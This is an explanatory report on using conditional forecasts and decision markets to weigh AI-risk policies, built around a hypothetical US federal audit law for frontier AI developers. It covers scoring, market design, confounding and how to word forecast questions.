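# Conditional Forecasts and Decision Markets for Choosing Responses to AI Risk

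## What conditional forecasts and decision markets are

A conditional forecast is a probability or other estimate for an outcome, assuming that a stated condition holds. When the condition is a policy, forecasters usually estimate how likely the outcome is if a government adopts the policy and how likely it is if the government does not. In a decision market, these estimates come from trading. People buy and sell contracts on the outcome under each option, and the prices inform the choice between the options or, in more ambitious designs, determine it.

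### What a forecast of danger leaves open

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs large panels, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their forecasts of what this report calls a major AI harm event, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031.

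A legislator who believes all of this still doesn't know what to vote for, because the 62% is the same whether the bill concerns audits, licences, liability or chip exports.

The survey contains forecasts that are conditional on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The published highlights do not connect this policy forecast to the catastrophe forecasts. A legislator would want to compare the chance of a harm event if a government restricts a release with the chance if none does.

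### One law and three questions

One possible response to AI risk is a law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from June 2026, describes two examples. Illinois had recently passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have a government centre license the auditors, who would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risk.

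Whether Congress will enact anything of the kind is uncertain. Transformer expected the draft to stall. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was a little more hopeful after the 2026 midterm elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he called the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster "probably possible", but thought the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto would be hard to reach.

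For the running example, suppose that Congress either passes a federal audit law by the end of 2027 or does not, and that the outcome of interest is a major AI harm event by the end of 2031. (The dates are invented, and so are all the prices below.) One can then ask:

- How likely is a major AI harm event by the end of 2031?
- How likely is it if Congress passes the audit law?
- How much would passing the law change it?

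An ordinary forecast answers the opening question, and the Institute's panel nearly provides one. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one in four gives about 16%, and the superforecasters' figures give about 18%. These estimates are rough because the product of two medians may not equal the median of the products.

A forecaster who is asked how likely the harm is *if the law passes* considers only the futures in which Congress passes it and estimates the share of those in which the harm occurs.

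The question about change concerns the policy effect, which is the difference that adopting the law would cause if everything settled before the choice stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) also distinguishes between traditional, conditional and causal questions, and treats the causal one as what people really want to know. Subtracting one conditional forecast from another may not give the policy effect, because a confounder can make the law and the harm occur together even if neither causes the other. For example, a frightening near miss could prompt Congress to act and also signal more trouble to come.

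### Scoring a forecast

A probability between 0 and 1 is never simply right or wrong, so forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

Suppose someone forecasts a 16% chance of the harm event. If the event has not occurred by the end of 2031, the score is 0.16² = 0.0256. If it has, the score is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.7056. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

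An average score over many questions is better evidence of a forecaster's skill than a single score, which is very weak evidence because events with a 16% chance do happen. A forecaster who answers 16% on a hundred questions, sixteen of which resolve yes, has an average score of 0.1344.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *r*. The score that he or she should expect is

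*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *r* equals *q*. So forecasters who want a good score do best to report what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Scoring is also a reason to ask about harm events rather than extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reissued in October 2026, argues that no published probability of AI-caused extinction rests on a validated model or method, and that policymakers should not treat these numbers like other forecasts. The essay limits this criticism to existential risk and calls quantified forecasting in general a good thing, and one of its writers advises the panel that produced the 62%. Observers could at least confirm or rule out a harm event with 50 deaths at the end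 of 2031, and the forecasters would still be alive to be scored.

Conditional forecasts are scored less often. If a forecaster gives a probability of 12% with the law and 18% without it, and Congress passes the law, only the 12% forecast gets a Brier score. The six-point difference, which is what the legislator cares about, can't be scored either way because only one of the two conditions can occur.

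### Reading a price as a probability

A market can also produce a forecast, in place of a single forecaster. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a major AI harm event occurs by the end of 2031 and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 16% values the contract at about 16 cents, so they expect to gain on average by buying at 13 cents or selling at 20. As people with different information trade, the price settles where buyers and sellers balance. One can read a price of 16 cents as a rough consensus that the chance is 16%.

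At any moment there are two prices, the most that anyone offers to pay and the least that anyone will accept. The head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, writing in Asterisk (2026), says the usual convention is to take the midpoint as the implied probability. With bids at 15 cents and offers at 17, the implied probability is 16%.

The price only approximates the probability. Money that a trader locks up until 2031 can't earn a return elsewhere, which lowers the price, and a dollar may be worth more or less to the trader if an AI disaster has just happened.

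### A bet with a refund

In *Policy Markets*, a short web page from April 1996, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that markets make conditional forecasts using bets that are called off unless a stated condition comes true. His example was that year's US presidential election. One set of bets on war would be void if Clinton lost, and another would be void if Clinton won.

A trader pays 12 cents for a contract on the harm event, on condition that Congress passes the audit law by the end of 2027.

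| What happens | What the trader receives | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress does not pass the law | the 12 cents back | 0 |
| Congress passes the law; a harm event occurs | $1 | +88 cents |
| Congress passes the law; no harm event occurs | nothing | −12 cents |

The refund turns the price into a conditional probability. Let *p* be the chance that the law passes, *q* the chance of harm if it does, and *c* the price in dollars. With probability 1 − *p*, the trader gets the money back and breaks even. With probability *p*, the trader holds an ordinary bet with an average profit of *q* − *c*. The expected profit is therefore *p*(*q* − *c*), which is zero when *c* = *q*, however likely the law is. If two traders agree that the chance of harm under the law is 12%, both should buy below 12 cents and sell above it, even if one thinks Congress will almost certainly do nothing and the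 other thinks the bill is certain to pass.

The factor *p* does shrink the expected profit from being right. A trader who believes the true figure is 15% expects to make 3 cents per contract if the law is certain to pass, and 0.9 cents if it has a 30% chance of passing.

Refunds are also a nuisance to run. Astral Codex Ten names them as one reason why prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions (the other is that sports betting brings in more customers). Hanson already had a way round the paperwork in 1996. An exchange takes $1 and hands back four assets, each of which pays $1 in one combination of events and nothing in the other three. The exchange runs no risk, because exactly one of the four will pay. With an invented 30% chance that the law passes, the prices might be:

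| | Harm event by end of 2031 | No harm event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law passes | 3.6 cents | 26.4 cents |
| Law does not pass | 12.6 cents | 57.4 cents |

The two assets in the top row together cost 30 cents, which corresponds to a 30% chance that the law passes. Someone who wants to bet on harm under the law trades the 3.6-cent asset against that top-row pair, at an exchange rate of 3.6 to 30, or 12%. If the law fails, both sides of that trade are worthless, but everyone who started by splitting a dollar still holds the bottom-row assets, one of which now pays in full. This has the same effect as a refund, and nobody has to undo a trade.

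### Comparing the two prices

In the bottom row, 12.6 divided by 70 is 18%. The market's estimate is therefore 12% with the law and 18% without it, a gap of six percentage points, or a third of the risk without the law. The left-hand column adds up to 16.2 cents, the price of the unconditional contract. You can't tell from that price alone whether the law makes a difference, because it would be the same if the estimate were 16.2% both with and without the law.

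*Conditional Markets*, a set of conference slides by Hanson, compares the chance of war if the US moves its troops with the chance if it does not. The outcome can also be a quantity. The slides pair the dismissal of a chief executive with the company's share price, and a rise in interest rates with unemployment. In the audit case, the contract could pay in proportion to the dollars of AI-caused damage, and its price would then estimate the expected loss.

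A comparison of two prices can still rank the options correctly when both prices are wrong. If traders are too pessimistic about AI and both prices are twice what they should be, at 24 cents with the law and 36 without it, the law still looks like the safer option. But its benefit looks twice as large as it is, which matters when someone weighs that benefit against the cost of the audits. The errors in the two prices also may not match.

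### Three ways to get the numbers

The simplest method is the paired question, which consists of two conditional forecasts of the same outcome, one if a government adopts a policy and one if it does not. An analyst can put it to one adviser or to fifty, without money or an exchange.

In a policy-contingent tournament, many forecasters estimate the same outcomes under the same set of alternative policies. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a closely related study on AI, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change under various assumptions about what language models can do and which safeguards are in place.

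In a decision market, traders bet real or play money on each option, and the organiser normally cancels the trades on the options not taken. Someone also has to specify how the prices will be used. They may be one piece of advice among several, or they may determine the choice through a decision rule such as "adopt the audit law if harm is at least three points less likely with it than without it".

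Far more money goes into markets on whether a policy will happen than into markets on what it would do. Asterisk counts 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion in trades, on the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. The largest were on whether the US government would shut down, who would be nominated to the Federal Reserve and whether the US would ban TikTok. Hanson complained in 1996 that people used the Iowa Electronic Markets to bet on who would win an election and not on what would follow from it.

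### Where the methods came from

In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson dates decision markets to 25 April 1996, when he posted the idea of called-off bets. He describes them as a combination of two older ideas: that speculative markets are good at pooling information, and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific decision. By 2000 he had extended the scheme to a form of government he named futarchy. Under the proposal in his short manifesto *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define and manage a measure of national welfare, while speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when the market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected welfare. The full academic version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through thirty-three design issues.

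The tournaments grew out of the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. American intelligence agencies used early forecasting tournaments to track risks such as wars and outbreaks. Asterisk recounts that by 2017, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Peter Scoblic were promoting tournaments as a source of policy knowledge and a way to make political arguments less heated. Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute lists conditional forecasts of policies, including policies to reduce nuclear risk, among its main lines of work.

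## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

Even if two conditional forecasts are both correct, a confounder such as the frightening near miss can make a useful law look dangerous when we compare them.

### A law that works and looks harmful

This example uses invented numbers in place of the 12% and 18% used so far. There is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident before Congress decides, meaning one that is alarming but well short of a major AI harm event. Congress passes the audit law with 60% probability after an incident and 10% without one. Without the law, the chance of a major AI harm event is 10% after an incident and 2% otherwise. The law cuts each of these chances by 40%, to 6% and 1.2%.

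It is easiest to count futures. Out of 1,000, an incident happens in 200.

| | Futures | Chance of harm | Expected harm events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident, law passes | 120 | 6% | 7.2 |
| Incident, no law | 80 | 10% | 8.0 |
| No incident, law passes | 80 | 1.2% | 0.96 |
| No incident, no law | 720 | 2% | 14.4 |

Congress passes the law in 200 of the 1,000 futures. Those futures have 8.16 expected harm events, a rate of 4.08%. The other 800 have 22.4, a rate of 2.8%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other makes it seem that the law adds 1.28 percentage points of risk.

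We find the policy effect by changing only the law and keeping the incidents the same. If Congress passed the law in all 1,000 futures, there would be 12 harm events in futures with an incident and 9.6 in the others, for an overall risk of 2.16%. If Congress never passed it, there would be 20 harm events in futures with an incident and 16 in the others, for an overall risk of 3.6%. The law actually lowers the risk by 1.44 percentage points, or 40%.

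In symbols, let *A* be the adoption of the law, *Y* the harm event and *u* the state of the world before the choice (here, incident or no incident). The conditional forecast is

P(*Y* | *A*) = Σᵤ P(*Y* | *A*, *u*) P(*u* | *A*),

and the risk if Congress adopts the law whatever the state of the world is

P(*Y* | do(*A*)) = Σᵤ P(*Y* | *A*, *u*) P(*u*).

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an action imposed from outside. The two formulas differ only in their last factor. The conditional forecast averages over the worlds in which Congress would adopt the law, 60% of which contain an incident, while the other formula averages over all worlds, 20% of which contain one.

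If the law had no effect, the conditional forecasts would be 6.8% with it and 2.8% without it, so the distortion alone would make it seem to add four percentage points of risk. The law actually lowers the 6.8% by 2.72 points, so it still seems to add 1.28 points. It would have to cut the risk by about 59% for the two forecasts to be equal.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) gives a medical example in which 54% of patients on one treatment have good outcomes, compared with 56% on the other. Yet the first treatment does better in each of the two groups of patients, by 50% to 25% and by 90% to 80%. According to the paper, a doctor can't tell from these figures alone which treatment to prefer. The choice depends on what the grouping variable is and whether it influenced who got which treatment.

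More accurate forecasts would not help. Hanson's exchange, which splits a dollar into four assets, gives the probability of every combination of law and harm. If the law itself raised the risk from 2.8% to 4.08%, with no incidents involved, the four prices would be the same. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows more generally that, without further assumptions, one can't compute an action's effect from the joint probabilities of action and outcome if nobody observes their common cause.

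### How adoption and danger become entangled

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls this problem "decision selection bias" and traces his discussion of it to a talk in October 1999. It arises when the deciders use information that comes out after traders have set the prices. Traders anticipate this, so the price of a contract that counts only if the policy goes ahead partly reflects their guess about what the deciders will have learned.

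The incident in the audit example is a common cause, since it affects both the law and the harm. Anders_H, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gave a small, complete example of a common cause in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). Voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush want to know whether their choice affects the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and the election result makes no difference to whether the attack comes in any of them. Kim Jong-Un stays in power in four states. Clinton wins two of these and Bush wins the other two, and there is an attack in one of each pair. In the remaining three states, rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

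If someone could impose either winner, the chance of an attack would be 2/7 in either case. But Clinton wins in three of the possible states of the world and Bush wins in four, and each set includes one state with an attack. A market would therefore put the chance of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, and the voters would pick Bush even though he is no safer. Everyone in the story knows all of this, including that the choice has no effect, and the traders price the contracts correctly, so the error doesn't come from ignorance.

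Readers objected that the example seemed contrived, and one asked when people learn whether Kim has fallen. If traders already know, both prices are 1/2 with Kim in power and zero without him, which removes the confusion. As Anders_H replied, the problem comes from events that happen after trading and before the decision.

There is also a real case, though it involves a share index rather than conditional contracts. In 2004 the S&P 500 moved closely with the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, and several commentators inferred that his re-election would raise share prices by about 20%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) point out in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* that bad economic news was hurting both share prices and Bush's chances. On election night, leaked exit polls and then the actual returns moved his chances for reasons that had little to do with the economy.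 The contract fell from 55 to 30 while the index fell by 1%, then rose to over 90 while the index gained about 1.5%. Those movements imply an effect of 2.5% to 4%, so the commentators' figure was at least five times too big.

A government may also adopt a policy because it expects danger. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), imagines a market in which carbon emissions are more likely to rise if a climate treaty becomes law than if it doesn't. That could mean the treaty is useless or even harmful. But rising emissions could also damage the climate enough to frighten voters into demanding a treaty. In forecasts about AI, this reversal of cause and effect seems the most likely source of error. Forecasters at a 2023 workshop, for example, expected limits on computing power to be more likely after a catastrophe.

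The dates in the running example have this flaw. Congress has until the end of 2027 to act, so a disaster in early 2027 would count as harm and could also be the reason for the law. Counting only events from January 2028 onwards fixes this, but a near miss in 2027 could still lead to both the law and a disaster in 2029. Dynomight makes the same point about a company that fires its chief executive. Betting on the share price two years later rules out a falling price as the cause of the firing, but not a new owner who means to fire the executive and then wreck the company.

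Adopting a policy can reveal something about the people who adopt it. Dynomight gave the example of a 2022 play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The market probability was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related markets implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the difference was probably because a no-fly zone could lead to war between NATO and Russia. But declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might send tanks as well.

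Forecasts conditional on an audit law could make the law look worse or better than it is. A Congress that passes one may be alarmed by something outsiders haven't seen, which would make the law look worse. Or it may be a competent Congress that will also pay for good incident response and hire good people. Harm would then be less likely for reasons unrelated to audits, which would make the law look better. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found an example of this second bias in the 2004 Democratic primaries. Traders expected John Edwards to win 55% of the two-party vote if the party nominated him, against 50% for John Kerry. But Edwards had only a 15% chance of the nomination and was behind in delegates. If he came back to win it, he would probably have turned out to be a very good campaigner, and the 55% takes that into account. The party would not necessarily have got 55% if it had nominated him because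 of the market price.

Adoption may also reveal something about the policy itself. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives the example of a hypothetical act of Congress that promotes Crocs. The chance of high sales is 5% without the act, and the act adds either three or five percentage points, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out the size of the effect, and signs only if it is five points. The forecast conditional on the act is therefore 10%, but signing it regardless of the study would give 9% on average. Similarly, if Congress waits for a pilot study of audits before it votes on requiring them, forecasts of harm under the law will be lower partly because passage suggests that the pilot went well.

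Finally, the condition can change what people take the policy to be. The Illinois and federal versions of an audit law, for example, give auditors different jobs. Someone asked to imagine that "an audit law" passes may picture a frightened Congress and a strict bill, because in the example 60% of the futures with a law follow an incident. A legislator with a weak bill would learn little from that forecast. Epidemiologists have a requirement that addresses this problem, stated in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, that an exposure has the same effect however the person came to be exposed. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding. Mothers who choose to start may continue for longer than mothers whom a programme persuades to start, so the same label covers different treatments. Naming the bill in the condition helps,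 but it also makes the condition less likely to occur.

People disagree about how often this problem leads to a wrong decision. Hanson thinks it rarely does. In *Decision Selection Bias* he draws a company's possible share prices, with and without its chief executive, as an oval. Traders know only the oval, while the board knows the exact point and acts on it. For one shape, chosen to be the worst case, the market prices favor keeping the executive even though, given what the traders know, the company should dismiss them. For most other shapes, the prices favor the right choice. But Hanson did not base the shapes on actual policies. Governments pass safety laws largely because something has frightened them, so there is more reason to worry here than in the typical case.

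### Asking for the effect directly

The easiest remedy is to explain the problem to forecasters and ask them directly about the policy's effect. An organiser could ask, "If a coin toss decided whether Congress passes the law, how likely would a major AI harm event be if the law passed, and how likely if it didn't?" A forecaster who understood the audit example would answer 2.16% and 3.6%.

Nobody will actually toss the coin, so the answers can't be scored. Suppose an organiser scores them anyway, using the outcome if Congress passes the law. Harm occurs in 4.08% of the futures where Congress passes it, so a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 4.08%. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty about the event being scored, which here is harm when Congress passes the law, although the question was about harm when the coin decides.

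A market has the same difficulty because it can only pay out on things that happen, so the direct question has to be put to a panel. The organiser then has to trust that the panellists imagined the coin toss and did not just think about the sort of year in which such laws pass.

### Fixing the confounder in the condition

A forecaster can instead estimate the harm for each combination of law and incident. After an incident the answers are 6% with the law and 10% without it, and if there is no incident they are 1.2% and 2%. Each pair shows the 40% cut. Weighting the pairs by an ordinary forecast of the incident, at 20%, gives the overall figures:

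0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1.2% = 2.16% with the law

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% without it

A legislator who votes after the incident question is settled doesn't need the weights and can use the relevant pair.

*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) sets out Pearl's back-door criterion, which gives the conditions under which this works. The policy must not influence any of the fixed variables, and together those variables must block every path by which an earlier cause leads to both the policy and the outcome.

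The ban on conditioning on variables that the policy influences is easy to break by accident. Suppose the contract counts any serious incident up to 2031, and the law's auditors reduce harm only by preventing incidents. Forecasts for "an incident and the law" and "an incident and no law" would then be the same, as would the two forecasts for futures with no incident. The law would seem to do nothing, because each comparison leaves out its only benefit, which is making incidents less likely. To avoid this, the contract must count only incidents that happen before the vote.

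The requirement to block every path is harder to meet, because an analyst can adjust only for the confounders they have thought of. Suppose that incidents come in two kinds, which the forecast question doesn't distinguish. Half are bad, with a 16% chance of harm without the law, and Congress passes the law after 90% of them. The other half are mild, with a 4% chance of harm without the law, and Congress passes it after 30% of them. On average, an incident still means a 10% chance of harm without the law and a 60% chance that the law passes, as before, and the law still cuts every risk by 40%. But the correct forecasts after an incident are now 7.8% with the law and 5.5% without it, because bad incidents make up three quarters of the cases with a law and only an eighth of those without one. Weighting the forecasts as before gives an overall risk of 2.52% with the law and 2.7% without it. An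 analyst who adjusted for incidents would therefore report that the law cuts the risk by 7%, when it actually cuts it by 40%.

One could add the severity of the incident to the condition, and perhaps the party in power, the pace of AI progress and the state of relations with China. Five yes-or-no confounders make 32 combinations and so 64 conditional forecasts, which would be tedious for a panel and would leave very few traders for each contract in a market. Even with the incident alone, the contract on harm with a law and no incident has only an 8% chance of counting. Anders_H thought this remedy was impractical because it needs so many markets. He also expected people to argue about what the confounders are and to change their minds while the contracts were still running. One reader, who had worked on the mathematics, replied that the number of markets need not grow so quickly if most of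 the variables have no direct influence on one another, though he did not know how to get the right quantities from a market.

Dynomight also dislikes this method, because the result depends on how one defines the thing being held fixed. "Serious AI incident" is at least as hard to define as "recession", Dynomight's example. Still, holding one large and obvious confounder fixed is worth the effort. Doing so recovers the whole effect in the original example. In the version with hidden severity, the estimate falls far short of the true effect but has the right sign.

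### Specifying how the policy comes to be adopted

Another approach is to condition on the policy being adopted in a way that has little to do with the confounders, without trying to control for them. In *Conditional Close Election Markets*, a 2011 post, Hanson proposes counting only near ties. If voters turn to Republicans when war looks likely, war deaths can be higher under Republicans even if Republicans are better at limiting them. But a country that elects a Republican by a handful of votes should be in nearly the same situation as one that elects a Democrat by a handful. As the permitted margin shrinks towards zero, the two situations become identical except for the winner. The argument assumes that the expected outcome under each party changes smoothly with the margin.

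For the audit law, one could compare the chance of harm if the bill gets 60 or 61 votes in the Senate, just enough to overcome a filibuster, with the chance if it gets 58 or 59. The problem is that close votes are uncommon. Hanson counts six of 57 presidential elections in which the winner's margin was below 1% of the vote, so a contract that also names the winning party has about a 5% chance of having its condition met. Dynomight adds that closeness itself can have effects, for example if a candidate who narrowly lost would stir up riots. A Senate vote is also less like a coin toss than an election is, because party leaders count likely votes before they schedule one and may never hold a vote that would fail by two.

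Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest using an outside event that makes adoption more likely and has no other connection to the outcome. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a senator's retirement for family reasons would raise the chance of passage by 20 points, with or without an incident. The law's overall chance of passing then rises from 20% to 40%, and the chance of harm falls from 3.056% to 2.768%, or by 0.288 points. Dividing 0.288 by 0.20 gives the law's true effect, a 1.44-point reduction in the chance of harm, without requiring any forecast about incidents.

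The division also multiplies errors by five, so an error of a tenth of a point in either harm forecast moves the answer by half a point, a third of the effect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that this sensitivity makes such markets tempting to manipulate. They also show that betting markets tend to overprice unlikely events, and that in horse racing the overpricing is worst below 5%, where both of these forecasts lie. Few people have any reason to trade contracts that combine AI disasters with senatorial retirements.

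### Choosing at random

Random choice is the only remedy that deals with confounders nobody has listed, because when a lottery decides whether the policy goes ahead, nothing about the world can influence both that decision and the outcome. Using a lottery every time would defeat the purpose of forecasting, so the proposals use one rarely.

In a 2006 article that he quotes in *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a scheme in which the decider rolls two dice. If both show a one, a coin toss makes the decision. Otherwise, the decider chooses freely. Only the contracts that cover the double one and the coin toss are informative. The dice are unrelated to AI incidents, so 20% of the futures behind those contracts contain an incident, and the prices should be 2.16 cents and 3.6 cents. Dynomight describes a similar scheme with a twenty-sided die, in which bets count only when a coin toss makes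 the decision.

With the twenty-sided die, each option's contract has a one in forty chance of counting. The expected profit from spotting a one-cent error is therefore a fortieth of a cent, which won't attract much research. For a related case, Dynomight proposes raising the stakes as the chance of counting falls. Here, bets forty times larger would restore the expected profit but tie up far more money.

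*Decision Selection Bias* describes a less harmful scheme, which is to randomly reject 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone through. Occasionally dropping a good idea does less harm than adopting a bad one. One of Hanson's readers asked whether the contracts would have to specify that the rejection was random, and in the audit example they would. If a contract on harm without the law covered every reason for the law's absence, its price would move only from 2.8% to 2.85%, because ordinary failures in Congress would be far more common than random rejections. A contract that counted only after a random rejection would trade at 6.8%, and comparing that with the 4.08% price with the law gives the correct 40% cut. This is the law's effect in the futures where Congress wants it, which is a reasonable thing for Congress to ask about.

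But somebody has to let a die overrule Congress. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* noted that such schemes work only for decisions by people who opt in: someone worried about a lawsuit from Apple can't commit Apple to deciding by lottery whether to sue. An outside group running a market on federal legislation is in the same position. (Having the prices themselves make the decision is another way to shut out hidden information, and whether that works is a dispute of its own.)

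Smaller decisions are easier to randomise. Dynomight suggests that a wealthy funder collect proposals for a hundred expensive trials, open a market on the result of each, run a random 5% of them and use the prices to choose another 10%. A regulator could similarly choose at random which AI developers to audit first, and let people bet on how many serious faults are later found at each. Those prices would measure the effect of auditing one developer while its competitors are not audited. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* also lists the condition that one subject's exposure does not affect another's outcome. Developers copy each other's safety practices and race each other to release, so auditing all of them could have a larger or smaller effect than the one measured in the lottery.

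## Writing the questions and asking a panel

Before asking for forecasts, an organiser has to define what counts as the audit law. "If the US adopts strong AI auditing" is too vague, because one forecaster may picture a voluntary code and another a federal inspector who can halt a release. Their forecasts will then differ even if they agree about everything else.

### Stating the option

A usable condition specifies who acts, what they must do, by what date, and what happens if they refuse. It should be detailed enough that a stranger could read the statute and decide whether Congress met the condition.

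Question writers can borrow wording from Illinois's SB 315. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the yearly audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

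A federal condition for the running example might read as follows (the details are invented):

> By 31 December 2027, the US enacts a federal law requiring certain companies to hire an independent auditor every year, starting no later than 31 December 2028. The law applies to every company that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate. The law lets a federal agency fine a company $10 million or more for refusing an audit or misleading an auditor.

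The size of the fine matters because $3 million is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. A forecaster who expects companies to pay it and carry on would expect little benefit from the audits.

Conditioning on the powers and budget written into the statute is safer than conditioning on enforcement, such as the agency fining at least one company before 2030, because Congress sets the powers and budget on the day it adopts the law. Agencies tend to fine companies after something has gone wrong, so futures with a fine would contain more accidents, and the confounding described in the previous section would return.

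The "no law" branch covers every outcome that fails the condition, including a weaker federal law. If legislators are choosing between a strong bill and a weak one, the organiser needs three options. Illinois plans to start its audits in 2028 whether or not Congress acts, so the "no law" forecast is for a world with some audits, and the difference between the two forecasts is what the federal law would add. The condition should also state whether the federal law overrides the Illinois one.

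*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much work this rewriting can take. One expert described a possible "warning shot" in which AI takes an important part of many people's lives out of their control. The question writers turned this into a list of countable events in a single country, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. For each draft, the writers considered how much of the original worry it captured, how it could wrongly resolve as yes or no, whether anyone could check the answer, and how much effort it demanded of forecasters.

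The audit condition would wrongly resolve yes if Congress passed an audit law that exempted military suppliers and every large developer qualified for the exemption. It would wrongly resolve no if Congress set the revenue threshold at $600 million. A writer can fix both problems by requiring that the law cover at least the five developers with the highest revenue. Each fix makes the question longer, though, and some forecasters will stop reading it carefully.

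### Choosing the outcomes

The outcome needs an equally careful definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage sets how large a harm event must be, but someone also has to decide whether AI caused it. For human extinction, McCaslin and colleagues counted events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year. An organiser could use that test, and should have the same people apply it under either policy. Otherwise, auditors might uncover AI's part in accidents that would have been taken for ordinary failures, and the law would seem to have caused disasters that it only helped to identify.

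Counting harm events from January 2028, as the previous section suggested, is still too early for this condition. The first audits could start as late as December 2028, so a disaster in March 2028 could count against the law before any audit had begun. Counting from January 2029 avoids this but leaves only three years in which to count events.

Forecasters get little feedback from a question about a catastrophe, even a well-defined one. On the invented figures of 12% with the law and 18% without it, the most likely result under either policy is no harm event, and nobody can confirm that until the end of 2031. Panels therefore also forecast indicators that can be measured sooner. For the audit law, these might be the number of serious AI incidents in 2029, or the share of auditor-reported faults that companies fix within 90 days.

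An indicator can improve while the risk stays the same. Suppose that without the law there is a 40% chance that a developer reports a serious incident in 2029, and that a major harm event follows with 30% probability if one does and 10% if none does. The overall risk is

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

With the law, the chance of a reported incident falls to 20%. If nothing else changes, the risk falls to 14%. But companies facing auditors may start to classify borderline incidents as minor. The few that they still report would then be the worst ones, and some dangerous ones would go unreported. If harm follows with 40% probability after a report and 12.5% without one, the risk is

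0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 18%.

The indicator has halved, but the law has achieved nothing. To detect this, the organiser must ask how likely harm is at each value of the indicator *under each policy*, rather than assume that the link between them is the same under every policy.

The indicator can also get worse as the danger falls. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A law that combines audits with compulsory reporting could increase the number of reports even as the number of incidents falls.

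Whether an indicator suggests more or less risk may even depend on its wording. McCaslin and colleagues' experts thought extinction was more likely if AI took control away from many people in the way described above. A reader of the researchers' forum summary, *Conditional Trees* by Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024), found this surprising, since such a shock might frighten governments into acting. One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. She added that in another of the Institute's projects, with many of the same people, the worried group thought extinction was *less* likely after a series of warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. Perhaps the experts expected governments to respond to deaths but not to frozen bank accounts, though the difference could also be noise.

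### Finding questions worth the effort

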